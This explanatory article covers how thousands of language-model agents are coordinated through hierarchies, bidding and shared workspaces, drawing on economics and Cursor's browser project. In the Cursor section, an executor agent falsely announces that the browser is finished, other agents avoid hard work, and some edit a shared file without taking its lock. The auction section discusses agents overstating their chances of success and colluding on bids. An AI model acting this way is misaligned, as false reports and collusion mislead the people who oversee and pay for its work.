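# How thousands of language-model agents are directed through hierarchies, bidding and negotiation

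## Why thousands of agents cannot be instructed one by one

A language-model agent is a language model (a program that reads text and writes a reply) that runs in a loop, uses tools, and chooses its own next steps toward a goal. By 2026 companies were running thousands of these agents at once on a single task, such as writing a web browser or searching for a mathematical proof. No person can tell each of several thousand agents what to do. Engineers and researchers have tried two main substitutes: hierarchies, in which some agents plan the work and hand parts of it to others, and protocols, under which agents bid for work, negotiate over it, or claim it from a common list.

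### What an agent is, and how it starts another

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt, the text the model receives, from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a final message.

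The software around the model is called the harness. With one agent, it does little more than run the loop. With many agents, it also starts them, carries their messages and stores their work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a harness that gives every agent a queue of new tasks and messages from other agents. An idle agent wakes when something arrives in its queue, and the run stops when all the queues are empty or time runs out.

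Models read and write in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word by OpenAI's estimate. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, including both what it reads and what it writes. Each tool call lengthens the prompt, so a long job can fill the window, and the harness then typically replaces the history with a summary. Models also recall information less accurately as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports in every model to some degree. This is partly because a model relates each token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs.

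An agent starts another by calling a tool and supplying a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of one widely available harness, the new agent normally begins with a fresh context window. It gets its own standing instructions, its tools and the prompt, but none of the first agent's conversation, so the prompt has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision it needs. A "fork" is an exception, because it copies the conversation so far. When the new agent finishes, only its last message goes back. It may use tens of thousands of tokens on its task and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Each instruction or report passed between agents is a hand-off, and the reader does not get anything the writer leaves out unless it is also in a file that both can open.

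### The arithmetic of individual instruction

A person who spent one minute writing instructions for each of 10,000 agents would need 167 hours, or a little over four ordinary working weeks. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Someone who began writing at the launch and worked without a break at that rate would have instructed about 5,280 agents by then.

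A minute is also too short to instruct an agent. A person can type perhaps 40 words in that time, which will rarely cover the file paths and earlier decisions that a fresh agent needs. Somebody then has to read the answers. If 10,000 agents each return a 1,000-token summary, they produce about 7.5 million words, and reading a single round takes 500 hours at 250 words a minute.

More typists would speed up the writing, but the instructions would still go out of date. The example from here on is a smaller case, in which a company wants 1,000 agents to write a large spreadsheet program. At a minute each, the instructions take almost 17 hours to write. Long before the end, the first agents have finished, renamed functions, and found that two parts of the design do not fit together, so the instruction for agent 900 describes an outdated version of the program. Ten people could write all the instructions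 in under two hours, but they would then have the same problem keeping one another informed.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the programming-tools company Cursor, describes running into a mild version of this problem. An agent first drew up a plan of tasks for a web browser, then people started agents on the tasks by hand and nudged them whenever they stopped. More work got done, but the results were not much better, because the agents could neither communicate nor report on the state of the project as a whole. Sending every agent the same instruction would save typing, but it would not settle which agent does what. The three arrangements below move that decision away from the human.

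### Three ways to direct a thousand agents

In a hierarchy, the human writes one prompt for one orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. For the spreadsheet program, it might define 31 areas, such as formulas, charts and file formats, and start a planner for each. Each planner divides its area among 31 workers and does none of the work itself. The workers do not delegate further, so there are 993 agents in total. The number of agents directly under one orchestrator, here 31, is its span. The middle layer keeps the reports small enough for the orchestrator's context window. A thousand reports of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each total 1 to 2 million tokens, while 31 total at most 62,000. The human must still write the goal and everything the agents will not infer, which is a lot. With so much computing power behind one prompt, any vagueness in it affects the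 whole program. In Lin's project, the vague instruction to implement the published web standards sent agents deep into rarely used features, and Lin's team had to specify how fast the browser should be and which ready-made libraries were off limits.

In bidding, agents offer to do tasks instead of having a planner assign them. The standard form is the contract net, in which a manager announces a task, agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. The manager might announce the charts module and the tests it must pass, and agents would reply with an estimated cost and chance of success. The winner can then split its task and put the parts out for bids in the same way. In negotiation, agents also bargain over terms. The agent working on the charts might ask the agent working on the formulas for a particular function, and take over some of its testing in return. The human writes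 the goal and the rules of the market, such as what a bid must contain, how the manager chooses, and what happens when a winner fails. The scheme depends on calibration, meaning how closely an agent's stated chance of success matches how often it succeeds. The agents also need to differ, because a thousand copies of one model with the same tools would make similar bids, though some may already have the relevant files in their context windows.

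With a shared workspace, all 1,000 agents can receive the same prompt. The workspace holds the program's files and a list of open tasks. An agent picks a task, marks it as taken, does the work, saves the result and adds any new tasks it finds. Agents do not need to message each other. The human writes the shared prompt, the opening list (or an instruction to draw one up) and the rules for claiming work. Those rules are harder to write than they look because two agents can try to claim the same task at the same moment. The harness must either lock the list while one agent edits it or resolve the conflict afterwards. When Lin tried locking, 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three agents.

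Systems in use mix these. The standard team of Srinivasan and colleagues is a hierarchy, with one manager over eight programmers who cannot message one another, but all nine work in the same file directory. *InconLens* (2026) uses a different classification, which lists hierarchical, centralized and decentralized systems and systems with a shared message pool. "Centralized" there means that one orchestrator assigns all the work. These categories are based mainly on topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Bidding is not a separate category, because agents can send bids to a single manager or to each other.

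An ordinary program can also hold the plan instead of an orchestrating agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature in which a model writes a short script that starts the agents, repeats steps and stores intermediate results, so that only the final answer enters the model's context window. A run can use up to 1,000 agents, with at most 16 at a time by default. The closest real counterpart to the spreadsheet example is Jarred Sumner's use of this feature to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines in eleven days; 99.8% of the existing tests passed. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the new version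 of Bun was not yet in production when Anthropic published it. The task was also easier to delegate than writing a new kind of program. The old version already defined what nearly every file should do, and the tests already existed, so Sumner had far less to specify.

### One owner or several

Negotiation means something different within one company's group of agents than it does between companies. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams all share a goal. In such a group, a bid collects information about which agent is well placed to do which task. A bid can be wrong, but the agent's owner gains nothing from the error and can overrule any award.

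Suppose the charts module comes from another firm, whose own agent bargains over price and delivery date. That firm would benefit from overstating its cost or not mentioning that it could deliver earlier. No orchestrator has authority over both agents to settle a dispute, so the two sides have to rely on a contract or on payment held back until delivery. The humans also have more to do, because each owner has to write down the highest acceptable price, which information must stay private, and what the agent may agree to without asking.

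*Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of the field by Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), makes a related distinction between cooperation, in which agents align their objectives with a shared goal, and competition, in which objectives diverge or resources are scarce. It counts debate as competition because the agents present opposing arguments and a judge agent picks the winner. Classified by ownership, debate would usually count as cooperation, because one user sets up both debaters and wants the better answer whichever of them gives it. An experiment in which agents of one owner argue or bid is therefore fairly weak evidence of how agents would bargain for rival owners.

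### From role-playing teams to MegaAgent

Early teams were small enough that each agent could be instructed individually. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems for writing software, divided the work among roles such as product manager and programmer, and their designers wrote each role's prompt in advance, which is manageable for half a dozen agents.

*MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets agents write the roles of other agents. The user writes only the prompt for a "boss" agent, which divides the task and writes a prompt for the "admin" agent in charge of each part. An admin agent whose part is too large recruits other agents, which can recruit more, so the depth of the hierarchy depends on the task. Ordinary agents message only their own group, while admin agents also message one another. Every agent keeps a checklist. Admin agents send back faulty work from their group, and the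 boss agent reviews every group's results.

In the largest test, the boss agent played the leader of a nation who had to recruit ministers and produce detailed policies. The system generated 590 agents and finished in about 50 minutes. A person spending a minute on each agent would have needed almost ten hours. Four older systems given the same task used between one and six agents, and none produced complete policies. Without the hierarchy, the system stopped at 19 agents and left the policies incomplete. When the agents worked one at a time instead of in parallel, more than 100 were still unfinished after four hours.

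Five language models judged the 31 policies and rated an average of 27.4 as reasonable. The experimenters tested these models by asking them to tell 50 real national policies from 50 other texts, such as conversations and meeting summaries, and the judges were right 89% of the time. This tested whether they could recognize a policy, which is much easier than recognizing a good one. The figure of 590 agents doesn't measure how finely the system divided the work, because the health minister's prompt allowed it to recruit "lots of citizens" to test its ideas, and some of the agents were presumably such citizens. The run also took in about 22 tokens for every token it produced, which suggests that coordination requires a lot of reading.

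Later runs have used far more agents. An engineer at Cursor told the blogger Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak of the browser project. OpenAI's group had about 10,000, roughly seventeen times MegaAgent's total.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about directing such groups comes from theory, records of large runs, controlled experiments and the investigation of an incident. Theory can predict how delay or error should grow with the size of a group, but only for agents that behave as the theory assumes. A proof about a locking protocol normally assumes that agents release a lock after using it, which Lin's agents sometimes failed to do. Records of large runs have the scale that the other evidence mostly lacks, but they tend to come from the company that built the system and describe a run that worked, with no second run under a different arrangement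 for comparison. Controlled experiments supply that comparison for small groups. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated one of their tasks about 30 times for each combination of model and arrangement, using teams of nine, and the best arrangement for nine agents may not be the best for a thousand. Investigators of an incident can trace how one large group came to act as it did, but they cannot run it again with one thing changed to find out what caused it.

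## What theory says about hierarchies and markets of agents

### Links and hand-offs in a tree

If 10,000 agents could all message one another, there would be 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. A hierarchy needs far fewer links. If each orchestrator directs 10 agents (a span of 10), 10,000 workers need 1,000 orchestrators directly above them, then 100, then 10, then one at the top. That makes 1,111 orchestrators and 11,110 links, since every agent except the top one has a single link upward.

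In a hierarchy with four hand-offs between the top and the workers, an instruction can lose requirements on the way down. If each hand-off keeps a requirement intact with probability q, the requirement survives d hand-offs with probability q^d. Over four hand-offs, it reaches a worker intact 81% of the time at q = 0.95 and 96% at q = 0.99. Most tasks have several requirements. If there are ten, and hand-offs lose them independently, a worker receives all ten only 13% of the time at q = 0.95 and 67% at q = 0.99.

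A requirement lost near the top of the hierarchy affects far more workers than one lost near the bottom. Each of the ten orchestrators just below the top has 1,000 workers under it, while a loss at the last hand-off affects one worker. If each hand-off passes on a given requirement with probability 0.95, there is a 40% chance that at least one of those ten orchestrators never receives it.

A wider span makes the tree shallower. With a span of 100, the same 10,000 workers need only 101 orchestrators and two hand-offs. If a requirement has a 0.95 chance of surviving each hand-off, it reaches a worker 90% of the time. But each orchestrator then has to fit 100 reports, or 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, into its context window in every round. For requirements that apply to everyone, such as a list of permitted libraries, a shared file is a fix that uses fewer tokens. If every worker opens the file,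 there is only one hand-off, however deep the tree is. Instructions specific to one task still have to come from an orchestrator in the middle of the tree.

This arithmetic covers only requirements that go missing. It does not predict the error rate of a real team, because orchestrators can also catch errors when they check work, and workers can pick up errors from one another.

### What summaries lose on the way up

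The total length of the reports falls at each level up the hierarchy. Suppose each of the 10,000 workers writes a 1,000-token report, and each orchestrator condenses the ten reports it receives into one of 1,000 tokens. The workers write 10 million tokens in total, and the orchestrator at the top reads 10,000, an average of one per worker.

Most of what summaries leave out is routine, but an orchestrator cannot always tell what will matter elsewhere. In the spreadsheet program, a worker on file formats might find that some old files count dates from 1904 instead of 1900, while a worker on charts might find that a time axis is off by about four years. Each looks like a small local fault, so each planner could reasonably leave it out of its summary, even though anyone who saw the two together would suspect a single cause.

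The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same argument about national economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" is scattered among the people on the spot. Statistics for a central planner have to combine things that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must decide, with prices supplying whatever else they need to know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

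Part of this applies to agents. Copies of one model share the same general knowledge but differ in what each has read and tried since it started. What each has learned is easier to pass on than a shipper's sense of which boats are half empty. An agent can write its findings to a file, and another can read them using a few thousand tokens, although somebody still has to know that the file is worth opening.

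Hayek's remedy applies less well to language-model agents. A price condenses many facts into one number about scarcity, which is enough for someone deciding how much tin to buy. When a worker renames a function, the other workers need the new name, which a price can't convey.

### Giving orders or buying on a market

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using a market is costly. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employee instead makes one contract, agreeing to follow directions within limits in return for a wage. This is especially useful when the buyer cannot say in advance what work will be needed. A firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase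 expected firms to reach this limit because, as a firm gets larger, additional transactions cost more to organize and managers make more mistakes.

An agent's owner does not need even the single employment contract in Coase's account of the firm, because the agent follows instructions from whoever starts it and has no wage to negotiate. Among agents with one owner, this favors giving orders over using a market. Management still has a limit, because an orchestrator's context window fills up. When agents have different owners, the costs of finding prices and making contracts return.

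Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, replaced this kind of argument with counts of links and messages, for people or machines. The model has four arrangements:

- In a product hierarchy, each product has a manager with its own workers.
- In a functional hierarchy, workers of one type form a department, whose manager assigns them to tasks for every product.
- In a decentralized market, each product manager asks every suitable worker for a bid.
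- In a centralized market, a broker keeps track of the workers and chooses one when a product manager asks.

With n product managers and m workers, a decentralized market needs mn links. Each task takes 2m + 2 messages: m requests, m bids, an award and a report. A broker reduces this to m + n links and four messages per task, because the request and the report each take two messages to pass through the broker. The table gives these counts for the spreadsheet program, with 31 planners as the product managers and 961 interchangeable workers.

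| Arrangement | Links | Messages per task | If a manager or broker fails |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Product hierarchy | 961 | 2 | One area stops |
| Centralized market | 992 | 4 | One area stops, or all of them if it is the broker |
| Decentralized market | 29,791 | 1,924 | One area stops |

A functional hierarchy takes as many messages as a centralized market. It is somewhat more fragile, because everything stops if either the department's manager or the executive office above it fails.

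The product hierarchy does best on coordination alone, but it has two disadvantages in Malone's model. Its production costs are the highest, because workers reserved for one product can stand idle while another product has a queue. It is also vulnerable because each product has only one worker of each type, so production of that product stops if one of them fails. In the other arrangements, another worker can take over the task.

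Both disadvantages mostly disappear when workers earn no wages and their owner can copy them. An idle agent uses no tokens, and the harness can give its computing capacity to a busier area. When a worker fails, its planner can start another with the same prompt. A planner is harder to replace, because a fresh copy has only the information the old one saved to a file. So for a single owner, the case for a plain hierarchy in Malone's model is stronger with agents than with people, at least while planners have enough information to assign the work well.

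Cheaper communication doesn't obviously change this. Malone, Yates and Benjamin, in *Electronic markets and electronic hierarchies*, predicted that information technology would shift activity from hierarchies toward markets by reducing the cost of coordination. But Coase had pointed out that an invention like the telephone lowers the cost of organizing a firm as well as that of using a market, and that the outcome depends on which falls further. For language-model agents, both costs are largely the cost of reading and writing tokens, so cheaper tokens help both planners and bidders.

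### The contract net, message by message

The contract net began as a way for computers in a network to divide work among themselves. Smith (1980) demonstrated it in *The Contract Net Protocol* by simulating a network that tracked vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some computers could process signals but had no sensors, and others had sensors but little processing power, so each group needed partners from the other.

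A contract begins when the manager, here a computer without sensors, announces a task. The announcement briefly describes the task and specifies who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. In the simulation, a bidder had to have a sensor and be in the right area, and its bid had to include its position and a list of its sensors.

Idle computers rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one they prefer. The sensor computers preferred a nearby manager, so each waited to bid until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case a closer manager turned up. The managers wanted sensors of different types spread across their area. Each side therefore chose the other using information that only it had.

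The manager can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. The award includes whatever the winner needs to begin. The winner, now the contractor, sends interim reports if the manager requests them and a final report with the result. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again. Because contractors can put parts of their own tasks out for bids, a contract net can grow into a hierarchy.

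The bids in this example described the computers' equipment, which the computers had no incentive to misreport. The bids did not include a price or an estimated chance of success, both of which become important once the bidders are agents that may fail or that belong to different companies.

The number of messages is a more immediate problem. Announcing 10,000 tasks to 10,000 agents takes 100 million announcements. If every agent answered every one, that would add 100 million bids, followed by 10,000 awards and 10,000 reports. Assigning the same tasks directly takes 20,000 messages, one instruction and one report for each task. A broadcast channel can send an announcement to everyone at once, but each agent still has to read it. At 200 tokens per announcement, every agent would read 2 million tokens, though a task itself might take only tens of thousands.

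Smith built in several ways to reduce traffic. A manager can address an announcement to a few likely bidders, or skip the bidding and award the task directly if the right computer is already known. The eligibility rules also reduce traffic, and in a modern harness an ordinary program could apply them before a model reads anything. When nearly all the computers are busy, the protocol can run in reverse, with an idle computer announcing that it is free and a manager sending it a suitable task. This is similar to having agents claim work from a shared list.

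Dividing the 10,000 agents into 100 local markets, each with 100 agents and 100 tasks, would cut the announcements from 100 million to 1 million, but a task would never reach a better-placed agent in another market. A single broker would need only 40,000 messages for all 10,000 tasks, but it would have to handle every one. An agent could hardly fit the state of 10,000 others in its context window, so the broker would probably be an ordinary program with a database. Such a program can match tasks to agents only on facts that someone thought to record, which is also Hayek's objection to central planning.

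Agents from different companies also need a common format for these messages. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its skills and the address where other agents can reach it. A client agent can then send a task to a remote agent and track it through a set of defined states. A manager could use this to ask three firms' agents for offers. The protocol would carry the offers, but the manager would still need its own rule for choosing among them. It would also need its own way to check the result, because protocols like this do not in themselves solve task verification, as Bhatt and colleagues note.

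### Prices in place of messages between agents

In 1993 the computer scientist Michael Wellman tried to coordinate agents using only prices. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* describes WALRAS, a system in which agents trade goods in an artificial economy and the resulting trades are the plan. Wellman tested it on a transportation planning problem.

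The agents in WALRAS never deal with each other and need not know that other agents exist. Each good has its own auction. An agent sends the auction a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at every price, assuming that the prices of other goods stay where they are. The auction finds the price at which supply equals demand and posts it. Agents whose plans depend on that price send new schedules to the other auctions, and the process repeats until nobody wants to change anything. An older and simpler procedure works in steps:

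new price = old price + α × (demand − supply)

Here α is the step size. The price rises when the agents' total demand exceeds supply and falls when it is below supply.

With 10,000 agents and three goods, a round takes at most 30,000 schedules. Wellman had no precise result on how the work grows, but it seemed to depend heavily on the number of goods and much less on the number of agents. This suits thousands of agents competing for computing time or test machines much better than it suits programming tasks, because 10,000 different tasks would be 10,000 goods with one unit of each.

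Prices are also not generally guaranteed to settle. Under some standard assumptions about the agents' preferences and production methods, they do settle if a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Agents that need a test machine and computing time together break this condition, because they want less computing time when test machines get more expensive.

Standard theory also assumes that traders take prices as given and do not try to move them. People do this when each of them is a small part of a large market. Wellman points out that a designer can build this behavior into artificial agents, though only into those the designer controls. A single owner also has to give agents without wages a budget to spend, and deciding the size of each budget is a sort of central planning.

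### An auction for work that may fail

For a single task, theorists usually start from the second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey. Every agent states its cost, and the agent with the lowest stated cost wins and is paid the second-lowest stated cost. Under this rule, an agent does best by stating its true cost, whatever the others bid. Suppose its true cost is 30 and the lowest rival bid is 40. It receives 40 whether it bids 30 or 35, so exaggerating a little gains nothing, and if it bids 45 it loses a profitable job. Bidding below 30 makes a difference only when a rival has also bid below 30, and then winning means working at a loss.

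This assumes that the winner finishes the job. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) studies the case where the winner might fail. Only the agent itself knows its cost c and its probability of success p. If the finished task is worth V, the best choice is the agent with the highest pV − c.

Suppose the charts module is worth 100. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 30, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60. Agent B succeeds with probability 0.6 at a cost of 5, so its expected gain is 55. A should get the task. But if B states a probability of 0.8, its apparent gain is 75 and it wins. Its true expected gain is still 55, so the project gains 5 less on average than it would with A. B could win by stating any probability above 0.65.

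The manager can make the same mistake by choosing on price alone, even if no agent makes a false statement. An agent that is paid only when it succeeds has to charge c/p to break even, which is about 33 for A and 8 for B. The manager would therefore choose B, although the project is better off with A.

The ordinary extension of the Vickrey rule makes B's exaggeration profitable. It pays the winner the amount by which its presence appears to benefit everyone else. With a stated probability of 0.8, B receives 80 − 60 = 20, and its cost is 5. If B stated certainty, it would receive 40. Because the payment depends on the claim and not on the result, every agent has a reason to claim certainty.

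Porter and colleagues solved this by basing payment on the result. If the winner succeeds, it receives V minus the expected gain from the next-best agent. If it fails, it pays that expected gain. If B wins by overstating, it receives 100 − 60 = 40 on success and pays 60 on failure. Its expected payment is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, so after its cost of 5 it expects to lose 5, the same amount its overstatement costs the project. If both agents are truthful, A wins and receives 45 on success or pays 55 on failure. After costs, A expects to make 5.

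The rule works only if the bidder can pay 60 and the loss would matter to it. A company can put up a deposit, but an agent working for the project's own owner has no money to lose, and a fine in an internal account has no effect unless it has consequences, such as fewer future awards. The rule also requires someone who can tell whether the task succeeded. A test suite may be enough for the charts module, but a vague goal, such as making the program pleasant to use, is harder to score.

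Above all, the bidder has to know its own chances of success. If B believes that it will succeed 80% of the time, it expects a profit of 15 under the rule and still bids 0.8. The payments remove the motive to lie but don't correct honest mistakes. Such mistakes are likely, since *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested six models and found them poorly calibrated. A harness that keeps records could at least adjust the bids. If agents that state 0.8 have succeeded 60% of the time, it can treat 0.8 as 0.6.

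Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, deal with this by also collecting other agents' reports of how a bidder has performed. This helps when the bidder misjudges itself, or when it thinks it has succeeded and the customer disagrees. But using these reports makes the best allocation hard to compute. Their program took under a minute for 6 tasks and 50 agents but hours for 8 tasks and 70 agents. Because the time grows exponentially with the number of tasks, faster computers would not make the method practical for 10,000 tasks, and a market of that size would have to use an approximate allocation.

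Tasks that depend on one another, as most parts of a large program do, cause further problems. The charts module may be useless if the formulas fail, so a bidder's payment can depend on how reliable other agents are. Porter and colleagues proved that their strongest guarantee, that honesty is best whatever the other agents do, is impossible in the general case of dependent tasks. They could guarantee only that honesty is best if the others are honest too.

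### When the bidders are copies of one model

When agents are exact copies with the same tools and files, an auction among them requires a great deal of reading and picks a winner more or less at random.

It can also do harm. Suppose 1,000 copies of B each have a true chance of 0.6, and their honest estimates are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. A single copy would state more than 0.65, and so beat A, a quarter of the time. Among 1,000 copies, the highest estimate will almost certainly be close to 0.7, so the most overconfident copy beats A nearly every time and the project loses 5 on average. Polling the copies and averaging their estimates, instead of holding an auction, would give about 0.6 and the right answer.

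Fradkin and Krishnan consider a broader objection, that there are only a few leading models and whoever runs the system can observe how each performs. They reply that nobody can fully predict from a model's design how well it will do on a particular task. Besides its model, an agent also includes its tools, its surrounding software and any information its operator has given it. They concede that bidding adds little if an agent's estimate only repeats what the manager already knows.

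Copies of a model inside one company differ mainly in which files they have already read. The harness keeps a record of those files, so it can often find the best-placed agent without asking for bids. It can also fork that agent, including its conversation, as many times as it needs, and the owner pays mainly for the tokens each copy processes. There is therefore less need for an auction than among human contractors, where it rations the time of the best one.

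The case for an auction weakens further if tests can detect a failure and there is time for a second attempt. The manager can then give the charts module to B and turn to A only if B fails. If their failures are independent, the expected gain is 60 − 5 + 0.4 × 60 = 79, compared with 60 from choosing A outright. Even if B succeeds only on tasks where A would also succeed, the gain is 73. Neither figure depends on what B says about its chances. Using a second copy of B for the retry, instead of A, would help less because copies of one model are likely to fail on the same tasks.

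Auctions are easier to justify between companies, where the manager cannot see the other side's files or fork its agents. But Bhatt and colleagues note that Vickrey-type auctions are vulnerable to collusion, in which bidders agree to inflate their prices. If several firms' agents run on the same model with similar instructions, they could all arrive at the same inflated bid without exchanging a message. The second-lowest bid, which sets the price, would then be inflated too, and the manager would overpay.

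## Records of large software projects run by planners and workers

In theory, a single owner does better with a plain hierarchy than with a market, at least when the planners know enough to assign the work well. The most detailed public record of such a hierarchy comes from Cursor, whose engineers had agents build a web browser around the start of 2026 and a database engine in July 2026. They tried three other designs on the browser before using a hierarchy.

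### Three designs that failed

The browser, FastRender, began as Wilson Lin's side project. In the first design with many agents, every agent had the same role. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, then claimed a task, locking the file while it recorded the claim. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that locking slowed the agents down, and that some tried to take a lock they already held and others edited the file without taking the lock.

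Lin's team then dropped the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, but an edit failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, so agents chose small, safe changes, avoided the hard parts, and worked for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of structure, which may be right, but the team tried only a few versions of this approach, with models from late 2025.

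The second design was a pipeline. A planner wrote out the approach and what the agents had to deliver, and an executor took responsibility for the plan and started workers to carry it out. A judge then decided whether the job was done or needed another round. Workers could concentrate on narrow tasks, which solved many of the coordination problems. But a round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and the planner couldn't react to anything the workers discovered along the way. An agent working in the wrong direction continued until the next round.

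For the third design, the team merged planning into the executor, which could then change its plan at any time and did not have to wait for every worker. They later removed the judge. To keep the executor from drifting, they told it to rewrite its notes regularly instead of adding to them. But it began to pause at random, stop starting agents, write code itself and announce that the browser was finished when it was not. Lin's explanation is that the executor had too many jobs: planning, exploring the code, doing research, starting tasks, checking on workers, reviewing, editing, merging, and deciding when to stop. Lin does not report removing these jobs one at a time, which would have shown whether the problem was the number of jobs or one job in particular.

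### Recursive planners and isolated workers

The final design starts with one planner, which is responsible for the user's entire instruction and writes no code. It examines the current state of the project and issues specific tasks, but is not told which agent will pick them up. When part of the work is large enough to divide, the planner starts a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part and can start subplanners of its own. A worker takes one task and does it on a separate copy of the code. It cannot message other agents and has no information about the rest of the project.

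When a worker finishes, it writes one report, which the harness delivers to the planner that requested the task. The report covers the work done, concerns, departures from the instruction and anything unexpected. It arrives as a new message, which restarts the planner even if it had declared its part finished. The planner then fetches the latest code and can issue more tasks. Information then moves up to planners with wider views of the project. Summaries lose detail as they move up any hierarchy, but here a planner can also read the code, which contains much of what a report leaves out.

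*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview, includes a screenshot of one such hierarchy after almost 46 hours of work on page styling. It had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 per planner. The counters apparently show 12.9 billion tokens read and 514 million written, a ratio of about 25 to 1, close to the 22 to 1 in MegaAgent's largest test.

An earlier version also had an integrator, a central agent that checked and merged the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, finished work piled up. Revising the integrator's prompt did not help, so the team removed the agent and let workers merge their own changes.

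Lin reports several hundred agents at the peak of most runs, but about 2,000 at the peak of the browser project. The figures differ because a run means one harness on one large machine, which could handle about 300 agents, and the browser project used several machines. Lin's team, rather than a planner, split that project into several streams of work, each with its own instructions, harness and machine. At 300 agents each, 2,000 agents would need about seven machines. The record is therefore evidence that a hierarchy can direct about 300 agents from one set of instructions.

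During the week-long run, the agents made 10 million tool calls and, at the peak, about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) an hour. Neither figure is a good measure of progress. The project had nearly 30,000 commits when Willison wrote about it, which would average about 180 an hour even if all of them came from that week. Ten million tool calls in a week is about 60,000 an hour, so 2,000 agents running throughout would each have made one call every two minutes. Lin told Willison that agents spend a lot of their time thinking, which is partly why one machine could run 300 of them.

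### Leaving errors in the code

Lin's team at first required every commit to be correct. A typo or a changed function could stop the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix it, and many got in one another's way on the same repair. The team therefore let agents commit code with small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. According to Lin, errors did not pile up, and their rate stayed low and constant.

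A program can have a constant error rate and still almost never work. Suppose each commit adds one error on average and each error lasts for five commits. About five errors are then present at any time. If errors arise independently, the chance that a particular version has none is e^−5, or about 0.7%. Almost no version would compile, or turn into a program that runs, even though every error is fixed quickly.

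In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), an outside programmer using the pseudonym embedding-shapes describes trying to compile the browser two days after Cursor announced it. The build failed with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Lin concludes that a system like this needs a separate "green" version, made by an agent that regularly copies the code and repairs it before release. Cursor had not published such a version at the time.

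The errors were evidently not fundamental, since the project had working build instructions within days. In *12 posts tagged “cursor”*, Willison describes following them to build a browser that opened real pages. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them.

### Outside assessments of the browser

A program can display pages correctly and still be very hard to change. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star program, the firm's target for new systems. The architecture scored 2.1 because the components depend too heavily on one another. The firm sells the analysis tool it used and benefits from warnings about AI-written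 code, but it scored FastRender with the same models it applies to tens of thousands of other systems.

Software Improvement Group also estimates that programmers would need about 110 person-years to write this much code. That estimate reflects the volume of code, some of which was waste. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst calls the browser "incredibly bloated" and points out that two other browser engines, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each. Software Improvement Group counted over three million lines in FastRender, while Lin's first announcement mentioned over one million.

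Some critics blamed the lack of human reviewers. The forum commenter polyglotfacto wrote that the browser's central drawing loop made no sense and did not follow web standards. The commenter recommended having one agent work on one feature while a human expert checks the work at intervals, and argued that an agent acting as judge can't replace a human who is responsible for that part of the code.

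The programmer embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, with no outside packages for Rust, the programming language both projects used. It displayed Willison's blog correctly except for a missing image. This shows that displaying ordinary pages, the ability that Cursor's demonstrations relied on, did not require thousands of agents. It doesn't show that one agent could have built everything in FastRender, which was aiming at a complete browser. A capable programmer also steered the single agent throughout, while nobody steered Cursor's. Software Improvement Group repeats an estimate that Cursor's agents used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would cost several million dollars at list prices.

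### How unclear instructions grew into large mistakes

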